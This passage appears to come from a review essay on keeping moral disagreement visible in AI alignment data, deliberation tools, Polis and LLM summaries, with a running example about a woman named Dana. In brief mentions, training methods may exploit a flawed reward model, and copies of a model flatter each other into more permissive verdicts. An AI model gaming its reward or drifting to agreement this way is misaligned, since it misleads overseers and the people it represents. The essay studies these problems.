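Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale worked about 22% better than a two-point one. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but averaging the ratings, which discards the separate answers, did about as well as keeping them all. The result is a stronger argument against majority voting, which barely beat using one rater's answer, than for keeping a full record.

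The amount of data may also explain part of the difference. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the 1,761 replies, so the last of the five methods had roughly 260 replies to learn from. The yes-or-no version left out every neutral rating.

Toxicity is also the wrong outcome for judging whether a model represents people. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers for toxicity, and nobody measured whether they matched the spread of raters' views. A chatbot could become much more polite about Dana and still tell every user that she may refuse, even if raters disagreed about that.

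### A result that seems to favour ordinary training

In the 2026 study that supplied the penalty formula, Zhang and colleagues asked whether moral questions need a training method that preserves diversity. They expected the answer to be yes. They compared four methods that push a model towards the highest reward with FlowRL, which trains a model to produce answers in proportion to an exponential of their reward. The rewards came from the 1,000 moral scenarios in *MoReBench* (2025) and from 150 further scenarios that ask for reasoning within a stated ethical theory, such as Kantian deontology or Aristotelian virtue ethics.

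| Method | Qwen, general | Llama, general | Qwen, theories | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FlowRL (preserves diversity) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DAPO, the best reward-maximising method, beat FlowRL every time, but FlowRL always beat PPO and GRPO and had mixed results against REINFORCE++. Because FlowRL was the only diversity-preserving method in the comparison, the scores may reflect how well DAPO works more than whether diversity matters. The rewards came from a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's grading. It agreed with GPT-5 only 69% of the time on the theory scenarios, so some of the differences could come from methods exploiting its mistakes.

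The team's explanation is that good answers to moral questions are more alike than good answers to maths problems. In the six examples they plotted, high-scoring moral answers clustered together. They also looked at answers to a case in which a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a bad dress. Answers from three of the methods all listed the pros and cons, then advised writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately with the brand.

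This similarity probably results from how *MoReBench* awards points. Moral philosophers wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. The criteria include whether the answer identifies a certain consideration, weighs it against another or offers practical help. An answer that covers everything scores best whatever it concludes. For 30 of the scenarios, experts wrote good answers that reached opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. This is intentional, because the benchmark is meant to test reasoning without rewarding a particular verdict.

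For Dana, such criteria might reward mentioning that her brother can borrow the money and that she never promised to pay. A careful answer would get full marks whether it accepted her refusal or condemned it. A model that always accepted her refusal would score as well as one that gave each verdict as often as people do, so the benchmark could not detect the loss of the minority view. The training could also cause that loss by accident. With a penalty weight of 0.01 and a model that initially gives each verdict half the time, a meaningless difference of 0.02 in reward would make the model give the higher-scoring verdict 88% of the time.

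FlowRL would not reproduce the population's split with these rewards either. It matches the frequency of each verdict to its reward, so if both verdicts earn the same reward, it aims to give each half the time, however people voted. If the reward model were fitted to all 100 votes, the two verdicts' rewards would differ by ln 1.5, and FlowRL's target at its simplest setting would be 60–40. The choice of reward therefore matters at least as much as the choice of method. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, takes a similar position and warns against reading the results as evidence that diversity is unimportant. A fairer test for Dana's case would be to train both kinds of model on the raters' votes, ask each model the question several hundred times, and compare its verdicts with the 60–40 split.

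## Discussing moral questions without requiring agreement

The 100 people who judged Dana's refusal answered alone, so none of them had to defend a verdict or listen to the other side. Discussion can improve their answers, but it can also shift the balance between the two sides for reasons unrelated to Dana's refusal.

### What discussion adds and what it can destroy

A survey records what people think given the facts and arguments they already have. In a discussion, someone may point out that Dana's brother would need twenty years to repay a loan, which matters to anyone who accepted Dana's refusal because he could borrow. Someone else may raise a new reason, such as that paying for one sibling makes it hard to refuse the next. A verdict that a person keeps after hearing a good case against it is better evidence of conviction than a first reaction.

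A drawback of discussion is that it makes answers less independent. People who have talked to one another tend to give similar answers, so they count as fewer independent voters, just as similar models in a council do. If answers within a group have a correlation of 0.5, 100 people in groups of five count as only 33 independent people under the formula used earlier for councils. The margin of error on a 60–40 split then grows from about 10 percentage points to 17.

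Minority positions can also disappear. If people were put in random groups of five and everyone gave way to their group's majority, a 60–40 split would become about 68–32, even if nobody offered an argument. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, list further dangers: some people are heard more than others, some exaggerate their views to gain influence, and group loyalty can harden opinions. They describe the evidence on citizens' assemblies as mixed, since discussion sometimes brings opinions together and sometimes drives them apart.

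### A two-round procedure

A researcher can get some of the benefits and still see the damage by collecting private answers on both sides of the discussion.

1. Everyone fills in the form about Dana alone, before meeting the group.
2. The researcher forms groups of about five with mixed views, and asks a separate set of people to answer twice without any discussion.
3. Group members exchange reasons in writing, without names. They can question one another and correct facts, but nobody asks them for a joint verdict or tells them the vote count.
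4. Everyone fills in the same form again, alone. Those who changed their answer say whether a fact, a reason or a wish to agree moved them.
5. The researcher reports both rounds and prints the dissents in the dissenters' own words, leaving out only details that could identify them.

The results might look like this.

| First answer | Second answer: acceptable | Second answer: not acceptable | Total |
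|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Not acceptable | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The split moved by only four points, but 22 people changed their verdict. Some of them would have changed it without the discussion, since misclicks alone can make 18 people in 100 contradict themselves. Without comparing them to the people who didn't talk, a researcher could easily credit the discussion with changes it didn't cause.

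Dissents should be recorded in their original wording because summaries tend to soften them. One of the 36 might write, "She is making him start his life in debt to protect money she won't miss." A facilitator could summarize this as a concern about affordability, which would leave out the accusation.

In a group that splits four to one, the lone dissenter has to make the minority's whole case. The researcher could help by giving every group two good reasons for each verdict, taken from the first round. This may make the minority look larger than it is, but that seems acceptable because the exercise is meant to test arguments, and the first round has already recorded how common each verdict is.

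### Two older designs

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire, see how the others answered, and answer again, usually over several rounds. Paliwoda (1983) writes in *Predicting the Future Using Delphi* that the method's main aim was to reach consensus while limiting the effect of influential people. He calls consensus "an acceptable second choice" for questions that have no correct answer.

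Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970. Hsu and Sandford explain in *The Delphi Technique* that it tries to produce the strongest possible opposing views for policymakers to consider, rather than consensus. In Dana's case, the original method would count a narrower split as progress, while a policy Delphi would count it as progress if each side's case became clearer and harder to answer, even if nobody changed position.

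The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups and then privately answers the same questions again. Participants don't have to agree on anything. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit such polls with giving people an equal voice and time to think, but note that they take a lot of participants' time and are hard to run with very large groups.

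A deliberative poll can estimate how the public would divide over Dana after hearing both sides, but its fixed-option questionnaire reveals little about their reasons. A policy Delphi collects arguments from a panel of experts and interested parties, so it can't show how many people hold each view. The two-round procedure takes its private second questionnaire from the poll and its search for opposing arguments from the policy Delphi.

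### The Habermas Machine

Other designs do aim for agreement. Tessler, Bakker and their colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements meant to express what the group has in common.
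3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings under a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. The group sees the leading candidates and ranks them itself.
5. Members privately criticise the winner. The system drafts and ranks revised statements in the same way, and the group votes again.

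The experiments included 5,734 adults in the UK. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but a virtual citizens' assembly used a sample that matched the UK population. Participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to write the group's statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, though they still received stronger endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers rated the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view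 did not differ significantly between machine and human.

The criticisms helped. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the system saw the criticisms for some revised statements but not for others. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on the criticisms.

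Groups were also less divided after the AI mediation, but groups whose members only exchanged views were not. The measure was the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed, with a larger gap meaning less division. A shift from a 60–40 split to a 68–32 split raises the gap from 20 points to 36, so pure conformity of the kind described above would count as an improvement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) points out that majority positions did tend to gain support. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the AI's statements caused the shifts, but this doesn't rule out pressure from learning what the rest of the group would endorse.

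The researchers compared the wording of the statements with members' opinions. They estimated that the first statements gave each side weight in proportion to its size, and that the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. Dissenters therefore gained influence over the wording while their position lost support. Someone who read only the final statement would learn that the group had objections, but not how many people still held them.

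### The objection to optimising for endorsement

The Habermas Machine selects statements that people are likely to approve, and critics think this is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas never said that discussion should be steered towards agreement. The paper adds that participants need to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them, which a high approval rating doesn't guarantee.

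In Dana's case, all 100 people could endorse the statement "Families should support one another, and adults should be free to decide how they spend their money." It would score very well even though it leaves out everything they disagree about.

Two other criticisms concern the votes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that minorities should be guaranteed influence in every possible group, which good average results can't ensure. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) warns that someone might sway the outcome by submitting an extreme or insincere opinion.

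In the 2024 paper, the developers' basic defence is that people have to agree before they can act together. Tessler and colleagues concede part of the objection in their later paper. They accept that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements, and that the original design prioritised fair aggregation of opinions over their quality. They suggest that a different voting rule could give minorities more weight, and that participants could see and correct the reward model's predictions of their preferences.

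This is a reasonable answer for a group that has to issue a joint text, such as a committee writing a policy. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what people think, because a fairer compromise still leaves out the dispute. Changing the task would help more. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a developer could prompt the same system to bring out disagreement. For Dana, the system could draft one statement for each side, and only the people on that side would rank and criticise it. The dissenters' approval would then show that they recognise their own view in the statement.

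### Facilitators in a live discussion

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI in live conversation. Their two studies had 879 participants in total, in groups of three. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a donation budget among three charities, discussed the division by text for five minutes, and privately divided the budget again. The researchers then donated $7,200 according to the results, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

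The first study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675, also included rounds with no facilitator, so only it can show what facilitation adds. One of its facilitators mainly summarised the conversation. The other stepped in when it detected a problem, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons. Agreement is scored from 0 to 100, where 100 means all three members chose the same division.

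| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Average agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Inequality in number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly raised agreement or made participation more equal. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and the reason they gave most often across both types was that it included everyone. But in their ratings after each round, they reported feeling no more heard with a facilitator than without one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

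Facilitators did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. From the transcripts, the researchers suspect that facilitators made unusual proposals look more legitimate by repeating them, though they describe this analysis as exploratory. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the larger shift came from the facilitator that summarised less. Still, it is a plausible danger in Dana's case. If one person muses that she could pay half, and the facilitator asks the group what it thinks of the proposal to pay half, the facilitator has turned a passing remark into the option that everyone discusses.

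The study is a weak test of whether AI can help people who deeply disagree. Groups had a financial reason to agree, and over half of the unfacilitated groups ended in complete agreement, which left little room for improvement. People can also compromise more easily on a donation than on whether Dana did something wrong. The results are more useful as a warning about evaluation, since anyone who had asked participants only what they liked would have judged the facilitators a success.

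Those participants had also agreed to take part in a study that involved AI. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those already sceptical of AI. An AI facilitator could therefore skew who joins a panel.

### When models discuss a dilemma

Language models' moral verdicts also change when they discuss a question. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, classic dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule produces a better overall result. Each model first rated the act on its own, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group version, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, rated the act each time, and then wrote a final private judgement.

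Groups of models rated the acts as more acceptable than single models did. The average shift was 0.31 in log-odds, so discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by e^0.31, or about 1.4. In dilemmas about directly harming someone, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the shift was 0.59, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. If 40% of a model's solo ratings on such a dilemma were 5 or higher, about 55% of its ratings after discussion would be. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. The shift ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

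In one published transcript, two copies of a model discussed whether it was acceptable for a parent to hand over one of their two children to an enemy doctor, who would otherwise perform fatal experiments on both. The copies began with ratings of 2 and 3. Each praised the other's points, added another consideration in the parent's favour, and raised its rating a little. Both finished the discussion at 6, and their private ratings were 7 and 6. Neither copy argued seriously for a lower rating.

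Groups of people also become more willing to accept harm for a greater good, and a study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite attributes this to the groups paying more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some models instead become more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Their detailed results don't clearly support this, because the measure of impartiality fell or showed no significant change in all six models, while willingness to cause harm rose in five.

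Discussion may not have caused the shift either. The groups were told to work towards a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it, while the single models had no such instructions and wrote only one answer. A fairer comparison would have one copy of a model write six rounds of reflection alone, and another set of groups talk without being asked to agree. All six models are also old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

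Even so, a researcher who lets models talk should save each model's answer from before the conversation. When models answer separately, a divided vote reflects differences between them. After a discussion, the vote also depends on who spoke first and whether the researcher asked them to agree. Suppose five models split 3–2 over Dana and, after talking, all five accept her refusal. A record of only the second vote would omit the earlier split, and nobody could tell whether a good argument or politeness had produced the consensus.

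Each conversation should also count as one observation, however many models took part. To learn how discussion affects verdicts on Dana, the researcher would have to run the conversation perhaps thirty times with fresh copies of the models, vary the order of speakers, and label each recorded answer with a code for its conversation. People who talked in the same group should likewise share a code on their second-round answers.

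## Extending the procedure to thousands of people

A researcher can give the form about Dana to 1,000 people and count their verdicts as easily as with 100, and the larger panel gives a smaller margin of error. Reasons are harder to handle at that scale. Five people can read one another's reasons, but few people would read 1,000 explanations of what Dana owes her brother, so software has to select which explanations each person sees and which go into the final report.

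### What breaks at 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people each write one statement about Dana's refusal, and each votes on 50 of the statements. The table of votes then holds 50,000 of a possible million, so 95% of it is blank. Each statement gets about 50 votes, enough to estimate its overall support to within about 14 percentage points.

The procedure works much less well for small groups. On the full form, 3 of 100 people rejected the question. At that rate, 30 people in a panel of 1,000 would reject it. Suppose all 30 did so because they think income belongs to the whole family. Each statement would get an average of 1.5 votes from them, and about one statement in five would get none. Any two of them would have voted on only 2.5 of the same statements on average, so the table would contain little evidence that they agree.

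The final report also has limited space. If a 300-word summary gave each group space in proportion to its size, 3% of the participants would get nine words, such as "A few said that family money belongs to everyone." That leaves no room to explain that, on this view, Dana has no money of her own to withhold. A useful record has to give small groups more than their proportional space and state their size so that readers don't overestimate it.

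### How Polis works

Polis is the best-known software for this task. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Polis* as a way to map opinions. Development began in 2012, and according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), people have since used it in thousands of conversations connected to policymaking. It works in six steps.

1. Participants answer an open question with short statements, such as "Dana's money is hers to spend."
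2. They vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. The software chooses which statements each person sees.
3. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
4. A method called principal component analysis reduces the table to two dimensions, so that each person becomes a point on a map.
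5. A second method, k-means, divides the points into groups of people who are close together.
6. The report lists the statements that divide the groups and the ones that all groups support.

Reporting both kinds of statement has an advantage over a poll or a joint declaration because readers can see what the groups agree on and what divides them. This only works for groups that the software has found.

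### Where a small group disappears

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, examines steps 3 to 5 and doubts that any of them treats participants fairly.

Filling the gaps makes people look more alike than they are. Suppose all 30 people disagree with "Dana's money is hers to spend" and the other 970 agree. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the two sides are a full point apart. But only one person in 20 has voted on the statement, and everyone else receives the average, about 0.97, so the two sides' averages in the filled table differ by only 0.05. Grossi also objects that filling gaps assigns people opinions they never expressed. In this example, most of the 30 appear to agree almost completely with a statement they reject.

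Reducing the table to two dimensions with principal component analysis favours large disputes, because the method finds the directions in which people vary most. If everyone voted on everything, a statement that split people 60–40 would have about eight times the variance of one that only the 30 rejected (0.24 against 0.029). The map will therefore mostly show the dispute over whether Dana may refuse, unless many statements set the 30 apart. Principal component analysis is also not designed for yes-or-no data.

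The grouping step then has to assign the 30 people to groups. Polis normally forms between two and five groups. The Computational Democracy Project, which runs Polis, chooses the number using a score that compares how close people are to their own group and to the next closest group. K-means groups people so that the total squared distance from each person to their group's centre is small. Thirty people add little to that total, so they may end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

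The report can then present the view these 30 people reject as common ground. Suppose the software finds one group of 600 and another of 400 that includes the 30. "Dana's money is hers to spend" has 100% support in the first group and 92.5% in the second, so it looks like a statement that unites everyone.

A researcher could reduce the problem by having everyone vote on the same 20 statements and use their other 30 votes on the remaining statements. Any two people would then have at least 20 votes in common, and each shared statement would get 30 votes from the small group. The 20 statements should include the rare positions found in a pilot, or the shared votes will cover only the main dispute.

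### Proportional lists and lists that cover everyone

The report in step 6 could instead use statements chosen to represent the participants. Grossi gives two ways to score a list of statements. Let n_i be the number of statements on the list that person i approves of.

proportional score = Σ_i (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n_i)

coverage score = the number of people for whom n_i is at least 1

The proportional score gives a person less credit for each additional statement they approve of, while the coverage score gives no credit after the first.

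Suppose 600 people approve only of statements that defend Dana, 370 only of statements that criticise her, and 30 only of statements that reject the question. In a list of ten, the proportional score is highest with six statements for the first group, four for the second and none for the third. The third group would not get a statement until the list had more than 30 entries. The coverage score reaches its maximum of 1,000 when the list has at least one statement for each group, so the third group gets a place in a list of three.

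Coverage is the better rule for recording disagreement, but it would give the maximum score to a single bland statement that everyone approves of. A researcher could avoid this by counting people as covered only if the list includes a statement they chose as their main reason.

Neither score can be calculated exactly when most votes are missing. Software can estimate them by showing new participants the statements that seem promising based on earlier votes, but a small group's statements could then get too few votes if the first few voters happen to dislike them.

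### Summaries written by language models

Votes don't show why people agree or disagree, so organisers increasingly ask language models to summarise what participants wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides some of the best measurements of which views these summaries leave out.

The researchers first collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which scored summaries by 18 language models. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, they gathered 1,000 new opinions per question and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans.

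All 18 models represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Because of how the researchers converted the ratings, 0.08 corresponds to about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale that people used. For randomly chosen groups of opinions, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority doesn't explain the larger gaps.

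The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two tests picked out largely different people, with an overlap below 10%, as people can misjudge how common their views are.

These gaps are probably real but hard to interpret, because the judge model supplied the scores. Its ratings of individual summaries had a moderate correlation with people's ratings, about 0.48, which is much better than that of ordinary language models (none exceeded 0.4 on any measure). The judge may also give lower scores to opinions that are vague or oddly worded, whatever the summary contains. Self-described minorities often wrote that they were unsure, which is hard for any summary to represent. Models newer than those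 tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, may also do better.

More input didn't help much either. Average scores rose until the models had about 100 opinions to summarise, then levelled off.

### Testing a summary for erasure

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (May 2026) proposes three measures of what a summary leaves out. Software splits the summary into clauses, groups participants' contributions, and then scores how similar in meaning each clause is to each contribution.

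coverage = Σ_k w_k m_k

diversity = Σ_(k in M) s_k m_k / Σ_(k in M) s_k

erasure = Σ_x s_x (1 − m_x)

m_k is the closest match between any clause and any contribution from group k, and w_k is the group's weight. M is the set of minority groups, and s is the importance assigned to a group or a criticism. The last sum runs over criticisms x that someone flagged as important, and m_x is the closest match between criticism x and any clause.

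Suppose a summary about Dana has a match of 0.9 for the 600 people who defend her, 0.9 for the 370 who criticise her and 0.5 for the 30 who reject the question. Coverage is 0.89 if groups are weighted by size and 0.77 if they are weighted equally. Diversity is based only on the minority, so it is 0.5. If one of the 30 has written a criticism with an importance of 1 and its closest match is 0.4, erasure is 0.6. The coverage of 0.89 would reassure an organiser who saw no other figure. The proposal is to flag any group with a match below 0.7, but researchers would first have to check that threshold against people's judgements.

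The measures have weaknesses that matter for moral disagreement. Similarity scores are often high for sentences that contradict each other, so "Dana may refuse" could count as a good match for "Dana may not refuse". A group of 30 counts as covered if the summary closely matches what one member wrote, even if it misses what the other 29 wrote. If the software never identifies those 30 people as a group, the coverage and diversity scores leave them out.

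The proposal also traces each clause to the contributions behind it. Contributions similar to the clause are treated as likely sources, and a removal test checks them by deleting them and generating the clause again. If the clause comes back unchanged, the summary didn't depend on them. The test has to remove whole groups of similar contributions, because deleting one of 600 defences of Dana would change nothing. It also has to be run several times, since a language model may reword a clause by chance.

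Participants could then challenge clauses that misrepresent them. In the proposal's invented example, 12 of 200 people in a debate on urban transport want wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of them objects and chooses a better wording from three alternatives. Each person gets at least three challenges a round, and members of small groups get up to two more. But participants can force the organisers to reconsider a text only if enough active participants agree. If the threshold were 20%, for example, the 30 people in Dana's case would need 170 others to join them.

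Nobody has yet published results from a working version of this system. The simplest test is to show the summary to the 30 people and ask whether a stranger who read it would know that their view exists. The researcher can identify these people from their answers on the form, without relying on software. Their replies need to be reported separately, because if all 970 others recognised their views and none of the 30 did, the overall recognition rate would still be 97%.

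### Checking what nobody can read in full

Someone also has to check that a summary accurately represents the whole collection, because a model might include an opinion that nobody expressed. If people write 60 words each, a reader could get through 1,000 opinions in about four hours, but 50,000 would take more than 200 hours. Even the reader of 1,000 would struggle to remember whether a particular reason came up twice or 20 times. In their January 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe this as a problem of scalable oversight, the field of AI safety concerned with supervising work that people can't reliably check by themselves.

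One remedy they discuss is to have another AI system criticise the summary. They cite 2022 research in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. For Dana, the critic could look for an answer that the summary omits and quote it. A person could check that claim in a minute by reading the quoted answer and the 300-word summary. If the critic finds no omission, that is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because different language models often make the same mistakes. The researcher could test the critic by deleting a known view from a copy of the summary and checking whether the critic reports the omission.

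The other remedy is to split the task into parts small enough for people to check. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine, their AI mediator, would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Participants could inspect its statements at every stage. No one has tested this design on 1,000 people.

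The procedure could often lose the views of small groups. With random seating, about 74 of the 100 tables would have none of the 30 people who reject the question, and about 23 would have just one. Suppose each stage keeps a view only if at least two of its ten inputs contain it. A view held by 3% of people would then reach the final statement about 7% of the time, while one held by 40% would almost always reach it. The less common view could disappear even if every stage passed a human check.

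Passing on a list of positions with the number of people who hold each would solve this. The tables would report their single dissenters, the clusters would add up the numbers, and the last stage would show that 30 people rejected the question. Someone would still have to check that the software combined only statements that meant the same thing.

### Agents that speak for people

A more radical way to include thousands of people is to let AI agents attend discussions for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, an agent interviewed the participant, then represented them in a discussion with other agents. In another, the participant joined the discussion directly. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and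 wrote the policy using that interview and four invented ones.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches only one of their three satisfaction measures.

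| Measure | Agents' lead over single model | Direct discussion's lead over single model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% (calculated) |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% (calculated) |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The leads are in standardised units. On fairness, the difference between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

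"Direct discussion" also meant one person talking with four AI agents, so the study doesn't compare being represented with joining a discussion among people. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants split evenly. Some found it hard to keep up with the agents in the direct discussion, which may have made being represented seem better than it would have compared with a human discussion.

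Agents could also distribute influence unfairly. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, the researchers varied each agent's instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what its person wanted. Agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of any of four other models. With so many discussions, even small effects can be statistically significant. Still, someone who knows how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better model, could get more of what they want without having a better argument.

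Participants may well push their agents to be less cooperative. In the study with people, those who happened to get a less cooperative agent liked being represented, relative to taking part directly, more than those with a more cooperative agent did. One participant whose agent gave way felt it had been "steamrolled". But 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but haven't tested this.

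Agents may not compete over a moral question as they must over a budget. When the team first asked agents to write a policy in words, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Agents discussing Dana might likewise settle on a sentence about balancing family duty with independence. Their interviews with the people they represent would be more useful for the record than that sentence.

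People also have less reason to reconsider their views when an agent speaks for them. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after agents had spoken for them. The difference is small, and some of each change may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody answered twice without either kind of discussion in between. But Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that people must do the discussing themselves to get the main benefits of deliberation, such as changing their minds and learning to see the other side. They would use AI to translate, summarise and moderate. Anthis and colleagues also want agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. They think the case for agents is strongest in discussions that most people can't join because the subject is too technical or the information is confidential,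 but their experiment didn't include either kind.

### Simulated stakeholders

Agents can also argue on behalf of people nobody has interviewed. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps policymakers explore a decision. A language model proposes characters affected by a policy, each with a demographic profile and a set of values. The characters then debate under formal rules. They must quote any argument they object to, and they concede any objection to their own arguments that they leave unanswered. The final report evaluates each surviving position under several value systems, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

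KITA AI treats a failure to agree as a result and reports the reasons for it, unlike a mediator that looks for common ground. For Dana, it might produce a clear explanation of why someone who puts family duty first and someone who puts independence first can't accept each other's proposals. It couldn't show how many people hold either position because, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say, its output is not a consultation with the population. They publish no measurements of how well it works. They also warn that later steps can't recover a voice missing from the original cast. For example, if the model doesn't generate a participant who believes that income belongs to the whole family, that view will be missing from the debate.

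Whether simulated people agree also depends heavily on the rules they follow. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), only 6% of debates between simulated stakeholders ended in full consensus when they had to choose from a fixed list of actions, but nearly all did under a more structured procedure. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes the opposite danger to KITA AI's aim, in which simulated evaluators settle on the same option whatever values they have been told to hold. So neither deadlock nor agreement between simulated people is evidence of how divided the public is. Basing them on real people's survey answers doesn't solve this. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents built this way failed to reproduce either the starting opinions or the later changes of opinion of a South Korean panel that discussed nuclear reactors in 2017.

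A simulation is more useful before a consultation than in place of one. A researcher could simulate a debate about Dana, collect every position that comes up, and add any missing ones to the statements that all 1,000 people vote on. If nobody supports an invented position, each person has only cast one extra vote.

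## Acting on a divided record

A researcher can publish the 60–40 split over Dana and stop there, but some systems have to act on it. Software that awards hardship grants, for example, must either count Dana's money as available to her brother or ignore it. A company writing rules for a chatbot has to decide what the chatbot will tell everyone who asks.

### Three ways to reach one answer

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, argues that moral disagreement is unusually hard to handle because it isn't obvious what kind of solution it needs. When two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, a system can treat their opinions as evidence of whether it is. When they want different holidays, neither is mistaken, and the system should look for a fair compromise. A moral disagreement could call for either approach, or the system could ignore the disagreement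 and apply a moral theory. Robinson calls these three approaches epistemic, compromise and moral solutions.

A moral solution makes the grant software's decision depend on its designers' moral theory. If they judge acts by their consequences, the software will probably count Dana's money, because paying costs her little and spares her brother years of debt. If they think adults owe each other only what they have promised, it will ignore the money. The main objection is that people who reject the theory have no reason to accept the result. Designers could look for principles that everyone shares, but a principle like "keep your promises" doesn't help when Dana made none. They could also ask what people would agree to if they didn't know whether they would be Dana or her brother, but people can disagree about that too. Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest of the three.

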